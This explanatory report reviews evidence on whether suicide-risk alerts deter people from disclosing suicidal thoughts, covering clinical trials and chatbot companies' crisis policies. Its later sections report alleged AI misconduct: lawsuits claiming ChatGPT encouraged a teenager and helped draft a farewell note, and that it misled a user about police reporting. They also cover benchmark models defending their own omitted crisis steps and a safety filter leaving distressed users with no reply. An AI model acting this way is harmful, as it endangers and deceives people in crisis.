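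However, fear of consequences is common among people who hide suicidal thoughts. Matt Blanchard and Barry Farber asked 66 therapy clients why they had concealed suicidal thoughts from their therapist. About 70% feared practical consequences outside therapy, mainly involuntary hospitalization, which they thought could happen even if their suicidal thoughts were mild. Nearly half said they would be more honest only if that threat were smaller or they had more control over it. The study included only people who had hidden their thoughts, so it doesn't show how many patients in general hide them out of fear.

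Clinicians' responses may add to the problem. Obegi told Psychiatric News that professionals usually ask depressed patients why they feel as they do, but tend to go straight to a risk assessment when a patient mentions suicide. The patient may conclude that the clinician is deciding what to do with them rather than trying to understand them.

Being held in hospital can make people more guarded. Nev Jones and colleagues (2021) interviewed 40 people aged 16 to 27 who had been involuntarily hospitalized. Most said it had damaged their trust, including their willingness to admit to suicidal feelings, and some hid those feelings from clinicians they continued to see. People who feel coerced may still attend appointments but say less, which may help explain why, in the study of 825 patients described earlier, they were no less likely to keep to outpatient treatment. Jones's study had no comparison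 group of voluntary patients, so it can't show how much of the distrust came from compulsion and how much from a bad ward or the illness itself.

### When a high score triggers a phone call

Studies that survey volunteers by phone several times a day come closer to an automated alarm, because a high enough rating prompts someone to call. In *Suicide Risk Management in Ecological Momentary Assessment* (Knorr and Ammerman, 2025), adults who had recently had suicidal thoughts rated their thoughts three times a day for 30 days. If they rated wanting to die or thinking about taking their life at 3 or more out of 5, the researchers tried to phone them within 12 hours.

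Afterwards, 81 volunteers remembered having suicidal thoughts during a survey. Of these, 48 (59%) said they had hidden or understated them at least once, and 26 had done so repeatedly. Volunteers who had considered hiding their thoughts gave these reasons:

- Between 70% and 80% didn't want the researchers to contact them.
- Between 50% and 55% feared a wellness check.
- About a third feared involuntary hospitalization.

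The researchers completed 78 check-ins with 33 people, and none led to a police visit or a hospital stay. Volunteers feared what the authorities might do even though the researchers had told them at the start that survey answers alone would not bring emergency services. A company that promises to call the police only rarely may likewise find that its users are still afraid.

The most common reason for hiding was not wanting a call, so even a gentle response can discourage honesty. Most people who took part in a check-in thought it had helped, and 68% said it had reduced their suicidal thinking at least a little. But their ratings showed a much smaller benefit, about a quarter of a point on a scale from 4 to 20, and only when they had been feeling worse than usual. When Knorr and Ammerman asked what would have made reporting easier, 23 of the 43 people who made suggestions said they would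 be fully comfortable only without certain safety procedures, such as calls or wellness checks. Three said knowing someone would check in made them more comfortable.

These figures rely on memory, and there was no comparison group whose answers triggered nothing. Some people understate suicidal thoughts on any survey.

In *Intervening on High-Risk Responses During Ecological Momentary Assessment of Suicidal Thoughts*, Bentley, Millner and colleagues (2023) studied 434 adults and adolescents recruited during hospital visits for suicidal thoughts or behaviour. Anyone who rated their intention to kill themselves that day at 8 or more out of 10 saw a message saying that researchers might phone them, and could then change the rating before submitting it. Adolescents were significantly more likely than adults to lower it below 8. This may be partly because the researchers phoned an adolescent's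 parent before the adolescent.

The call can't have caused those changes, because nobody had phoned yet. Lower ratings in later surveys are harder to interpret, because the call may have helped, the person may have wanted to avoid another call, or an unusually bad moment may have passed. Volunteers were no less likely to complete surveys after an intervention, so they didn't seem to quit the study because of it.

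The best-designed test found no sign that monitoring deterred students from disclosing suicidal thoughts. *Examining the effects of response monitoring instructions on endorsements of suicidal ideation* (2024) randomly assigned 555 students to an online survey that was either anonymous or monitored. The two groups reported similar levels of suicidal thinking. When the monitored group's survey later became anonymous, that group's answers didn't change relative to the other group's.

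Random assignment makes this study stronger evidence about cause than either of the phone studies. But students have less to hide than people who were recently suicidal, and the consequence was contact from a researcher, not the police. The study was also too small to rule out modest effects. If 20% of students would normally report suicidal thoughts, a study of this size would miss a fall to 14% about half the time. That fall would mean losing nearly a third of the people who would normally disclose. In the invented example, losing one in fifty was enough to cancel the benefit of alerts.

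### Use of 988 has grown anyway

Fear of the police has not kept large numbers of people away from 988. According to Trans Lifeline, the line received over 10 million contacts in its first two years, an average of more than 400,000 a month. It now receives more than 600,000 a month.

Most Americans hadn't heard of 988 in April 2023, however, so contacts would have risen as more people learned the number, even if fear kept some of them from using it. To estimate how many calls fear prevents, researchers would need a comparison, such as how call volume changes after one line stops sending police without callers' consent and how it changes over the same period at similar lines that kept their policy.

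Some people who are admitted to hospital involuntarily later approve of the decision. Stefan Priebe and colleagues (2010) interviewed involuntary patients in 11 European countries. After a month, 39% to 71% of patients, depending on the country, thought their admission had been right. After three months, the range was 46% to 86%. Patients who agreed to an interview may have been less angry than those who refused, and those who approved of their admission might still not ask for help again. Hearing a friend say that a visit saved their life may also make a person more willing to ask for help.

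### Would chatbot users say less?

There seems to be no published experiment that tests whether people tell a chatbot less when an alert could follow. The closest evidence is *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026), a survey that asked 202 American adults with recent mental health concerns why they had turned to AI instead of a person for emotional support. The most common reason, given by 62%, was not wanting to burden or worry anyone, but 21% were afraid of what might happen if they told a professional. One respondent worried that nobody would look after her husband, who had Alzheimer's disease, if she were hospitalized.

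For that fifth of users, a chatbot that can call in outside help may bring back the danger they were avoiding. The others might react differently, although someone who doesn't want to worry a friend may not want the chatbot to alert that friend.

The participants also ranked six ways a chatbot could respond to a user who says they are thinking about suicide. Of these participants, 22% ranked an immediate connection to a human first and 25% ranked it last. Varadarajan and colleagues then scored how strongly each person preferred crisis resources or a human to further conversation with the chatbot, with zero meaning no preference. The average score was 1.30 among people with no suicidal thoughts in the past year, 0.54 among those with such thoughts, and 0.07 among those with at least two signs of high risk. The people in most danger were therefore roughly neutral about outside help. These rankings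 were for an imagined exchange, and people may choose differently in a real crisis.

AI was the only support for 16% of the sample, and 70% of that group had had suicidal thoughts in the past year. These people might tell nobody if alerts drove them away from the chatbot, but if it never alerted anyone, others might not find out in time to help.

Letting users choose a contact in advance, as OpenAI does for adults, may frighten fewer of them, but those who most fear disclosure are probably the least likely to sign up. Teenagers often don't get that choice. In *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025), one parent said of a suicidal message to a chatbot, "100% contact me." The experts agreed that parents should be told about explicit suicidal thoughts. They would not report ordinary sadness, and might first respond to a passing mention of suicide with a hotline number. The study asked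 parents and experts, but not teenagers. The lower ratings some adolescents gave when a call was possible suggest that some teenagers would tell a chatbot less.

*She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports that Sophie Rottenberg, 29, told ChatGPT she was suicidal but did not tell her therapist, her parents or her best friend. According to her mother, Laura Reiley, ChatGPT advised her to get professional help and confide in people she loved. Rottenberg died by suicide. Reiley has written that her daughter may have kept her darkest thoughts from her therapist because she feared involuntary commitment. An alert from ChatGPT might have saved her life, but if she had known one was possible, she might not have told ChatGPT either.

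## What have controlled studies of algorithm-guided and mass outreach found?

Researchers know more about the effects of offering help than of police visits. Several large programmes used software or a questionnaire to identify people at risk and offered them help, and researchers compared them with people who got no offer. Most of the people in these studies were patients or veterans already known to a health service, so the results may not apply to strangers using a chatbot.

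### How REACH VET chooses patients

REACH VET is a suicide prevention programme run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021) describe it in *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*. Once a month, a statistical model scores everyone who has used VA health care in the past two years, based on their diagnoses, medication, use of care, earlier suicide attempts and personal details such as age. At each of 141 facilities, the model flags the 0.1% of patients with the highest scores.

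A coordinator sees the names on a dashboard and alerts each patient's clinician. The clinician reviews the treatment, contacts the patient and offers changes, such as a safety plan, more frequent contact or help coping with stressful events.

In March 2017 the programme's clinicians tried to contact 43% of the patients flagged that month. By December 2018 they tried to contact 86% and reached 71% of those, so they still did not reach about four in ten flagged patients.

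### Comparing flagged patients fairly

Many flagged patients would have improved anyway, so McCarthy and colleagues needed a comparison group. They ran the model on records from 2014 and 2015 to find patients it would have flagged before the programme existed. They also followed patients just below the cut-off, whom the programme did not cover in either period.

The table shows how the share of patients with a recorded suicide attempt changed between the six months before the model picked them and the six months after.

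| Period | Highest-scoring 0.1% | Next 0.2% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the programme | −7 points | −3 points | −4 points |
| During the programme | −10 points | −4 points | −6 points |

Attempts among the highest-scoring patients fell by 10 percentage points with the programme and by 7 without it, a difference of 3 points. Patients below the cut-off also did 1 point better in the later period, for reasons unrelated to the programme. Subtracting that point leaves a benefit of 2 points. Economists call this a triple-difference design.

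After the researchers adjusted for age and sex, the estimated benefit rose to 5 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 3 to 6. Such a simple adjustment would not be expected to more than double the result, so the size of the benefit is less certain than the interval suggests. The study also counted only attempts that the VA recorded. Closer attention may have led clinicians to record more attempts, which would hide part of the benefit. But some patients may have concealed attempts because they knew a clinician was watching, as some volunteers in the phone surveys hid their thoughts.

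Over six months, the programme also led to about one extra completed outpatient appointment for every three flagged patients, about 8 fewer psychiatric admissions per 100 patients, and slightly fewer emergency visits. Patients without a recent safety plan were more likely to get one.

### REACH VET and deaths

There is no sign so far that REACH VET reduces suicide deaths. Among patients flagged in its first 16 months, 84 of 30,288 (0.28%) died by suicide within six months, compared with 92 of 36,602 (0.25%) similar patients before the programme.

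*The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk* (Dent, Cooper and McCarthy, 2025) followed more patients for longer. Compared with the rate expected without the programme, the suicide rate was 25% higher after 12 months and 8% lower after 24 months. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the 12-month confidence interval ran from 6% lower to 67% higher. There was also no detectable change in deaths from all causes.

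The programme may still have saved some lives. Preventing one suicide in ten would have meant about nine fewer deaths in the first group, and chance could easily produce a difference that large. Dent and colleagues calculate that they would need about 1.4 million patients to detect an effect of that size over a year. They point out that people who die by suicide are more often older, male and physically ill than people who survive an attempt. A programme could therefore reduce attempts without reducing deaths.

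*Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration’s REACH VET* found that the model missed 98% of VA patients who died by suicide, which limits what the programme can achieve.

In 2025 the VA launched a revised model, REACH VET 2.0. The original had 61 predictors, according to slides by McCarthy. The new one has 650, and its developers used the records of more than 7 million veterans, according to *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients*. The new model adds intimate partner violence and sexual trauma during military service as predictors, and no longer uses race or ethnicity. Critics had complained that the old model overlooked women. *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025) reports that the suicide rate among women veterans rose 24% between 2020 and 2021, nearly four times the increase among men. The new model could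 direct help to people the old one missed, but the VA will have to repeat its comparison to learn whether fewer of them die.

### An online course that increased self-harm

Gregory Simon, who compared false alarms to a car's blind-spot warning, led a large randomized trial of mild responses. Simon, Shortreed and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Offering Care Management or Online Dialectical Behavior Therapy Skills Training*, studied 18,882 outpatients in four American health systems. On a routine depression questionnaire, all of them had reported thoughts of death or self-harm on more than half of the previous 14 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three groups:

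- **Usual care.** These patients kept whatever treatment they had, and the researchers never contacted them.
- **Care management.** Staff sent regular messages asking about suicide risk, encouraged patients to get follow-up care and passed recommendations to their clinicians.
- **An online skills course.** Videos taught four skills from dialectical behaviour therapy (DBT), a structured treatment for people who harm themselves. The skills were mindfulness, mindfulness of a current emotion, acting against an emotional urge, and paced breathing. A coach sent messages encouraging practice.

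Both programmes were optional, lasted up to a year and added to patients' existing care. The researchers counted everyone assigned to a group, including people who ignored the invitation. Simon had explained why this matters in a 2019 post for Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute, warning that outreach may seem to work well "right under the lamppost", where the people who get left out aren't seen.

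Over 18 months, 540 people harmed themselves, 45 of whom died.

| Group | People who harmed themselves | Share over 18 months | Risk relative to usual care (97.5% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual care | 162 | 3.1% | – |
| Care management | 172 | 3.3% | 1.07 (0.84 to 1.37) |
| Online skills course | 206 | 3.9% | 1.29 (1.02 to 1.64) |

The percentages allow for the more than a quarter of patients whom the researchers could not follow for the full period. Care management made no clear difference to the risk of self-harm. Offering the course raised the risk by 29%, or about 8 extra people for every 1,000 offered it. If a company made an equally harmful offer to 100,000 people at similar risk, about 800 more of them would harm themselves within 18 months, with a plausible range of roughly 60 to 2,000. These figures include some people who did not intend to die, because medical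 records often don't reveal intent. The trial had too few deaths, 45 across three groups, to measure an effect on suicide.

### Why a mild offer might do harm

The increase could still be due to chance, since the lower end of the interval is close to no effect. It could also reflect better detection, if people in touch with a coach were more likely to seek treatment after harming themselves or to admit that an injury was deliberate. *Population-based outreach to prevent suicidal behavior among outpatients reporting frequent suicidal ideation* (Simon and Shortreed, 2021) reports a test for this. It counted only self-harm that led to death or a hospital stay, because people have less choice about seeking care for a severe injury. The increase was about the same, at 34%, but with fewer cases, the interval ran from 6% lower to 91% higher. Better detection therefore seems unlikely to explain the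 whole result, though the test can't rule it out.

Another explanation is that the course discouraged people. About 39% of those offered it took part, 12% continued beyond three months and 2% beyond nine. In both programmes, the people who started and then stopped within three months had the highest risk of self-harm, according to NIH Pragmatic Trials Collaboratory's *SPOT Finds No Reduction in Suicide Risk for At-Risk Adults* (2022). Those who refused outright had the lowest. The Mental Elf's *Low intensity treatments for self-harm or suicidal behaviour* quotes the researchers' suggestion that some patients were dissatisfied with such limited help and became "more discouraged". Someone who tries breathing exercises and feels no better may conclude that nothing will work. But people whose condition was already getting worse may have been more likely to quit, so the pattern among dropouts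 is weaker evidence than the comparison between randomized groups.

Patients in all three groups used other mental health services about equally, so the course did not seem to draw people away from other treatment. Simon blames the lack of immediate feedback, since coaches could not tell how patients took their messages. He thinks staff should stop contacting someone who finds the contact unhelpful. A chatbot usually gets a reply right away, but it gets no feedback from a user who closes the app.

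In an editorial on the trial, Barbara Stanley and Lisa Dixon suggested that the delivery method may have failed, rather than the therapy behind it (Psychiatric News' *Two Low-Intensity Outreach Programs Fail to Reduce Self-Harm Risk, Study Finds* (2022)). They also argued, in a passage quoted by the psychiatrist David Gratzer, that the trial was probably too small because most people with suicidal thoughts never harm themselves. A small sample could explain why care management showed no benefit, but it doesn't explain a significant increase in harm well, although small studies that do find an effect tend to exaggerate it. A problem with delivery would be little reassurance to a company, because short videos and automated encouragement are what it could most easily provide to millions of people.

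### Persuading people to use a crisis line

A randomized trial on Koko, an app where users support one another, was much closer to what a social platform or chatbot does (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention*). In August and September 2017, software flagged posts that suggested a crisis, and moderators reviewed the less certain cases. All 1,580 flagged users in the trial saw a list of crisis services.

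Half of them were also asked how likely they were to use those services. Anyone who answered "not likely" could choose from a menu of common worries and read a short reply to each. For example, users who feared the police read that crisis lines send emergency responders in fewer than 1% of cases. Of the users who answered "not likely", 42.5% chose this fear and 53% said they just wanted to chat.

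Several hours later, the app asked everyone whether they had tried any of the services, and only 41% answered. Among them, 49% of those who got the extra prompt said yes, compared with 40% of the others. If everyone who didn't answer had used no service, the figures would be 21% and 16%.

This is encouraging, because a few sentences of plain information may have persuaded some people to seek help. But the researchers relied on what users said they had done. They did not check whether users had contacted a service, or measure later attempts or deaths. They also can't tell whether the replies helped or asking the question was enough. Morris, one of the three researchers, co-founded Koko.

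The trial also gives a reason to be careful about accepting users' denials that they are in crisis. About a third of flagged users said they were not in crisis, either because the software was wrong or because they were writing about someone else. Yet more than 40% of those who answered the follow-up said they had used a crisis service. Some may have hidden their distress at first or looked for help for a friend.

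### Letters and text messages

Caring messages are short notes that express concern and ask for nothing in return. The psychiatrist Jerome Motto tested them on patients who had left psychiatric hospital and refused further treatment. *One Size Does Not Fit All*, a review, reports that the patients who received letters had fewer suicides over five years than those who didn't. Motto's trial is one of the few randomized trials of any suicide prevention programme to find a reduction in deaths. The review also describes a later trial in which suicidal military personnel who got caring texts made fewer suicide attempts over 12 months.

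The VA then tried the idea on a far larger scale. Reger, Legler and colleagues (2024), in *Caring Letters Sent by a Clinician or Peer to At-Risk Veterans*, studied veterans who had contacted the Veterans Crisis Line. Each was due to receive nine cards over a year, signed by either a clinician or a fellow veteran. The researchers randomized only the signatory, which made no difference. In the following year, 7.4% of those sent cards from a fellow veteran attempted suicide, compared with 7.6% of those sent cards from a clinician.

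To test whether the cards themselves helped, the researchers compared 87,926 veterans who were sent them with 139,576 contacts from veterans who weren't, mostly from before the scheme began. About 7.7% of the card group and 7.8% of the comparison group attempted suicide within a year. Deaths from all causes did not differ clearly, and the researchers did not count suicides separately.

Reger and colleagues also report that veterans who got cards were more likely to use mental health care, but that finding depends heavily on statistical adjustment. Before adjustment, 71% of veterans who got cards had an outpatient mental health visit, compared with 75% of those who didn't. The scheme started a few months into the COVID-19 pandemic, which may have changed both who called and how easily they could see a doctor.

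The veterans had never met the people who signed their cards, whereas patients in earlier trials knew the senders. If that is why the cards didn't reduce attempts, a caring message from a technology company might not reduce them either. The cards seem to have bothered few people, since only 70 veterans opted out. A meta-analysis of smaller studies, described by The Mental Elf, found that brief interventions did reduce repeat attempts, but the effect was strongest for short courses of psychotherapy, and there was little evidence on remote contact alone.

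### Randomized tests of AI alerts

*Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*, a trial published in January 2025, tested alerts from a model that predicts suicide attempts. It covered 596 appointments with patients the model rated as high-risk. At some appointments, a pop-up interrupted the clinician and recommended an assessment, while at others the same advice appeared less prominently in the patient's record. Clinicians were significantly more likely to assess the patient in person after a pop-up.

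The trial did not test whether assessments prevented attempts or deaths. Every patient's clinician got some form of alert, so the trial can't show what would have happened without the model. The researchers call for larger trials that compare pop-ups with ordinary care and measure the burden of frequent alerts on staff.

One such trial is planned in three large health systems. According to *Study protocol for a stepped-wedge, randomized controlled trial*, these systems usually screen patients with a questionnaire first, and may go no further if a patient skips it or denies having suicidal thoughts. A risk model could alert clinicians to some of those patients. In a stepped-wedge trial, every site eventually receives the intervention, starting at a randomly assigned time, and sites still waiting serve as the comparison group.

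No published randomized trial seems to have measured suicide attempts or deaths after an alert from a chatbot or social platform led someone to contact a user.

### How researchers kept large trials safe

Simon's trial shows that researchers can randomize thousands of people with frequent suicidal thoughts without withholding treatment. All participants kept access to their usual care, and the researchers randomly chose which of them to offer additional help. An independent safety board met three times a year to look for signs of harm.

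An ethics committee had ruled that the interim checks could not use the records of people who actively refused a programme. These people had a low risk of self-harm, so leaving them out made the programmes look more dangerous than they were. In 2019 the last interim check produced a warning. When the team reran the analysis with everyone included, the result fell below the agreed threshold for a warning, and the board let the trial continue. Shortreed, the trial's statistician, concluded that interim checks should include everyone who was randomized. The final results nevertheless showed harm from the course, which suggests that an increase of this size can be hard to spot while a trial is running.

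Consent was another difficult issue. Patients in usual care never knew they were in a study, and the others learned of it only when they got an invitation. Asking everyone for consent first would have respected their choice, but it would probably have excluded many of the reluctant people outreach is meant to reach. Koko's users had agreed only to general terms that allowed research on their posts. According to an article excerpted on downes.ca, experts later criticized Koko for treating another experiment as "nonhuman subjects research", which removed some protections for participants. Morris replied that social media companies do too little for people at risk, and that asking for consent might have discouraged users from taking part.

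Without a usual-care group, the skills course might have looked like a success, because about 96% of the people offered it did not harm themselves, and those who stayed beyond three months did better than those who quit. A company that looked only at its own users could easily have concluded that its main task was to get more people to finish the course.

The researchers had good reason to expect a benefit, because full DBT, with individual and group sessions, had reduced repeated self-harm among volunteers. Simon and Shortreed now wonder whether they skipped a step by going from studies of intensive treatment in a few hundred motivated people to a light version for thousands who had not asked for it.

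## What do AI chatbots do when a user seems suicidal?

Chatbot companies already offer help to far more people than any of those trials did. When someone writes about suicide to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Meta AI or a Character.AI character, the chatbot usually replies sympathetically and gives the details of a crisis line. The companies differ mainly in whether anyone outside the conversation finds out.

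### How five companies respond

OpenAI has the most elaborate system. It trains ChatGPT to acknowledge the user's feelings, refuse harmful information and suggest a crisis line, such as 988 in the United States or Samaritans in the UK. Separate software monitors conversations, and staff can alert an adult user's chosen contact, or a parent who has linked their account to a teenager's.

Anthropic's response stays inside the chat. *Protecting the well-being of our users*, a company post from December 2025, describes a classifier, a small AI model that looks for signs that a Claude user may be suicidal. If it finds them, a banner offers ways to call, text or chat with a crisis line. Anthropic described the process similarly in Axios' *Study* (2026). The company bars under-18s, so researchers had no teen accounts or parental controls to test, according to Futurism's *Fundamentally Unsafe*.

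Google's Gemini also shows crisis line details, and Google redesigned this feature in April 2026 so that users could reach a line in one tap. Character.AI displays a crisis line when a user enters certain phrases about suicide or self-harm. In November 2025, the company stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats with its characters.

Meta trains its AI to direct teenagers to expert help instead of discussing suicide with them. In February 2026 the company said it was building alerts for parents whose teenagers try to talk to its AI about suicide or self-harm. Meta reports some social media posts to police, but it doesn't seem to have said whether it would also report conversations with its chatbot.

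| Company | What triggers a response | Who reviews it | Who else may be told | Can staff call police about suicide risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT's reading of the chat, and monitoring software | Trained staff, before any alert | An adult's chosen contact, or a linked parent | For minors, under a 2025 commitment; no known policy for adults |
| Anthropic | A classifier | No known human review | Nobody | No known policy |
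| Google | Signs of crisis in the chat | No known human review | Nobody | No known policy |
| Meta | Talk of suicide or self-harm | No known human review of chats | Parents, under a plan announced in 2026 | No known policy for chats |
| Character.AI | Certain phrases | No known human review | Nobody | No known policy |

### Trusted Contact, step by step

Suppose Dana had told ChatGPT, instead of her friends, that everyone would be better off without her. OpenAI could alert someone only if Dana had already nominated a contact, perhaps her sister, and her sister had accepted. If the software flagged the conversation, ChatGPT would first warn Dana that her sister might be notified and suggest ways to tell her sister herself. Trained staff would then review the case, aiming to finish in under an hour. If they were also concerned, her sister would get an email, text or app notification asking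 her to check in on Dana, with a link to advice on how to do so. The message would not include a transcript.

The warning may be the most useful step, because Dana might call her sister before the alert goes out. But she might also say she was joking, or close the app. Users can remove their contact at any time, but OpenAI doesn't explain in its announcement whether removing the contact after the warning would stop the alert.

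A human review that takes an hour is quick, but not quick enough for someone who has already begun an attempt. ChatGPT may urge that person to call the emergency services, but the announcement doesn't mention OpenAI calling them. Leaving out the transcript protects Dana's privacy, but without it her sister can't tell whether Dana was venting or had a plan. If Dana doesn't answer her phone, her sister may well call 911.

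Many users may not know that ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature exists. A producer for NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) created a new account in September and saw no mention of it while signing up. When she asked about it, the voice version of ChatGPT suggested she was thinking of another app. OpenAI said the feature was not yet available in voice chats, and that in text chats ChatGPT "may" suggest setting it up when a user shows suicidal thoughts and significant distress. Users in that state are poorly placed to choose a contact and wait for that person to accept.

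Some people at risk want this option. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention charity, told NPR that people in focus groups drawn from its peer support groups liked the idea of choosing someone in advance, while they were thinking clearly. These people had lived with suicidal thoughts or survived attempts. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic in Alabama, thought people who had never told anyone might be more reluctant, because they often believe they are a burden. Trusted Contact may therefore work best for people who already have someone to turn to.

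### Alerts to parents

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. A parent and a teenager link their accounts, and trained staff review conversations that the software flags. If the staff see signs of acute distress, the linked parent gets an alert. Adult users instead choose a trusted contact to receive alerts.

In August 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections for users aged 13 to 17. *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, by the Youth AI Safety Institute, a research group at the charity Common Sense Media, used the same prompts to compare ChatGPT's behaviour before and after the launch. Testers posing as teenagers wrote about suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to parents, but none of those parents got an alert.

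A member of the institute that tested ChatGPT's teen mode described a tester who said she needed to make a plan to end her life and stick to it (Fowler, 2026, *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*). She continued for half an hour without triggering an alert. The institute received only four alerts in all its testing, all on accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive topics.

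OpenAI disputed the findings and defended how it links accounts, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026). The company also said alerts can take several hours to start working on a newly linked account. Fowler replied that alerts failed well after that period.

These tests are good evidence that a parent can't rely on an alert after a child's first disclosure. They don't show whether the software missed the conversations or reviewers dismissed them, perhaps after recognizing a test. They also don't measure false alarms. If OpenAI does wait for a pattern over several weeks, it probably spares some families a needless alarm, but a teenager in sudden danger could die in the meantime.

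Among prompts that clinicians thought called for a crisis resource, the share of ChatGPT replies naming a hotline fell from 33% before the launch to 23% after it. Referrals to a medical or mental health professional fell from 68% to 58%, although ChatGPT more often suggested talking to a trusted adult. That may be better advice than a phone number for a teenager with a supportive parent, but it may be much worse for one whose parent is causing the distress.

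The protections also depend on identifying teenagers. Over a week, testers sent about 1,000 prompts from accounts registered to adults. The prompts included hints of a younger user, such as middle-school homework, and the testers eventually said they were 13. OpenAI never moved those accounts to the teen version. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that three weeks after the institute published its results, the company said it had strengthened its age prediction.

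### When OpenAI would call the police

In August 2025, OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement, because conversations with ChatGPT are uniquely private. Staff reviewed conversations in which users threatened other people, however, and could contact police if they saw an imminent threat of serious physical harm.

OpenAI's position on minors changed within weeks. In an interview that September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "very reasonable" to alert the authorities about a suicidal young person whose parents could not be reached. ConsumerAffairs' *ChatGPT says it may start alerting authorities when suicide is mentioned* reports that he had not settled the policy, and that it was unclear which authorities OpenAI would contact or what information it would share. A few days later, in a post called *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, Altman committed the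 company to trying to reach the parents first, then contacting the authorities if harm was imminent. When OpenAI launched parental controls at the end of the month, it said it was still working out how and when to contact the authorities.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced any change to its August 2025 position for adults. Trusted Contact lets staff alert someone other than the police, but only for users who have signed up.

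In October 2026 OpenAI said it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. Constantin reports that the figure came in a post about preventing violence, and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that OpenAI gave no breakdown. Most or all of the referrals may have concerned threats to other people. OpenAI estimates that more than one million users show signs of suicidal planning or intent in a single week. Even if every referral had been about suicide, 200 would be fewer than 1 for every 5,000 of those users, so OpenAI is clearly not sending police to suicidal users on a large scale.

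This restraint is defensible because little is known about whether police visits prevent suicide. But an adult who tells ChatGPT that they are attempting suicide, and who has no Trusted Contact, may get no help unless they ask someone for it.

### Sophie Rottenberg and the lawsuits

Sophie Rottenberg died in early February 2025, 15 months before OpenAI launched Trusted Contact. She had left her job as a health policy analyst the year before and spent the summer travelling. Neither her parents nor her therapist knew she was suicidal. Her parents knew she was anxious and sleeping badly, and by late November she was using the word "depression", but they put much of this down to her job search.

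Months after Laura Reiley's daughter died, her best friend looked through her laptop and found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with ChatGPT. She had set up the chatbot to act as a therapist named Harry. Chatterjee reports that it had recommended the 988 crisis line, but nobody knows whether she called. Reiley believes that having the chatbot to talk to kept her daughter from opening up to other people. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, says that someone who intends to die needs a trained person who can assess the risk and get them into care.

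A person who had read the same conversations would probably have tried to reach her family. This is the best argument for alerts, because the people around her were willing to help and did not know she needed it. But she had chosen not to tell them, so she might never have named a contact.

Reiley and her husband decided not to sue, but other families have. OpenAI had faced at least a dozen lawsuits over delusions, self-harm or suicide by October 2026, according to Fowler. Jordan News' *A Concerning Gap in AI Chatbots* reports that Google also faces such claims and that both companies deny the allegations. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with several families, including the family of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida.

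The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died in April 2025, allege that ChatGPT encouraged him over several months and helped him draft a farewell note. OpenAI responded in court that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. If that is right, the repeated suggestions did not prevent his death, and no one at the company intervened.

In another case, the family of Joshua Enneking, a 26-year-old who died in August 2025, allege that he asked ChatGPT what would lead OpenAI to report him to the police. ChatGPT allegedly replied that such reports were rare and usually involved imminent, specific plans. The family say that he later described a plan like that and nobody came. OpenAI stated the month he died that it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, so if the allegation is true, ChatGPT had misled him about what would happen.

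Lawsuits give one side's account, and only of conversations that ended badly, so they can't show how many people a chatbot helped to stay alive. They do make failures to act much easier to see, because a family can find the whole conversation on a phone or laptop. A company is less likely to hear about a user who stopped confiding in others or was hospitalized unwillingly because of its alert. Fear of lawsuits could therefore push companies to send more alerts, whether or not alerts save lives.

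### Recognizing a crisis and responding to it

In October 2026, Nix reported in TIME that chatbots are good at spotting distress but frequently fail to refer users to help (*AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*). The research behind the article appears to be *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), a study from the company Scale AI.

Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. For each one, they listed what a good reply should do and how much each item mattered. Three AI models then judged the replies of 25 chatbot models by majority vote. On a sample of conversations, agreement between the AI judges and individual clinicians was slightly higher than agreement among the clinicians.

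The median model met 71% of the weighted criteria, and the best met 88%. Models nearly always avoided moralizing and harmful content, but the median model met only 46% of the criteria for calming the situation. Models did no better when the user was already acting on suicidal thoughts than when the user was only considering suicide.

In the most widely reported result, models missed at least one step that the clinician wanted, such as naming a particular crisis service, in 35.3% of the 36,337 scored conversations where they fully recognized the crisis. Rein and colleagues checked 200 of these incomplete conversations and found that models named a crisis line or emergency service in 77% and offered no route to human help in only 5.5%. That works out to about 2% of the conversations in which a model fully recognized the crisis. *35% of AI Chatbots Fail Mental Crisis Interventions* (Voss, 2026)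 therefore overstates the problem by describing the 35% as a failure to refer users to resources such as suicide hotlines.

Even a 2% rate would matter for ChatGPT, since 2% of more than one million users is over 20,000 people a week. The study doesn't show whether the true rate is that high, because the conversations were simulated, many were deliberately difficult, and the 25 models varied widely.

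It is also unclear whether every missed step was a mistake. Rein and colleagues showed models a reply that met a criterion their own reply had failed. The models usually identified correctly that it met the criterion, but they still chose their own reply and often generated arguments that leaving the step out was right. A clinician might disagree, or might accept that another phone number would make the user feel brushed off. The researchers leave that question to clinicians and product designers.

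A poorly targeted safety filter can be worse than an incomplete answer. One model returned no response in 7.5% of conversations, including about a third of those where the user was becoming more agitated but fewer than 1% of those about planning a suicide. A test that only checked for harmful content would have counted every empty response as a success.

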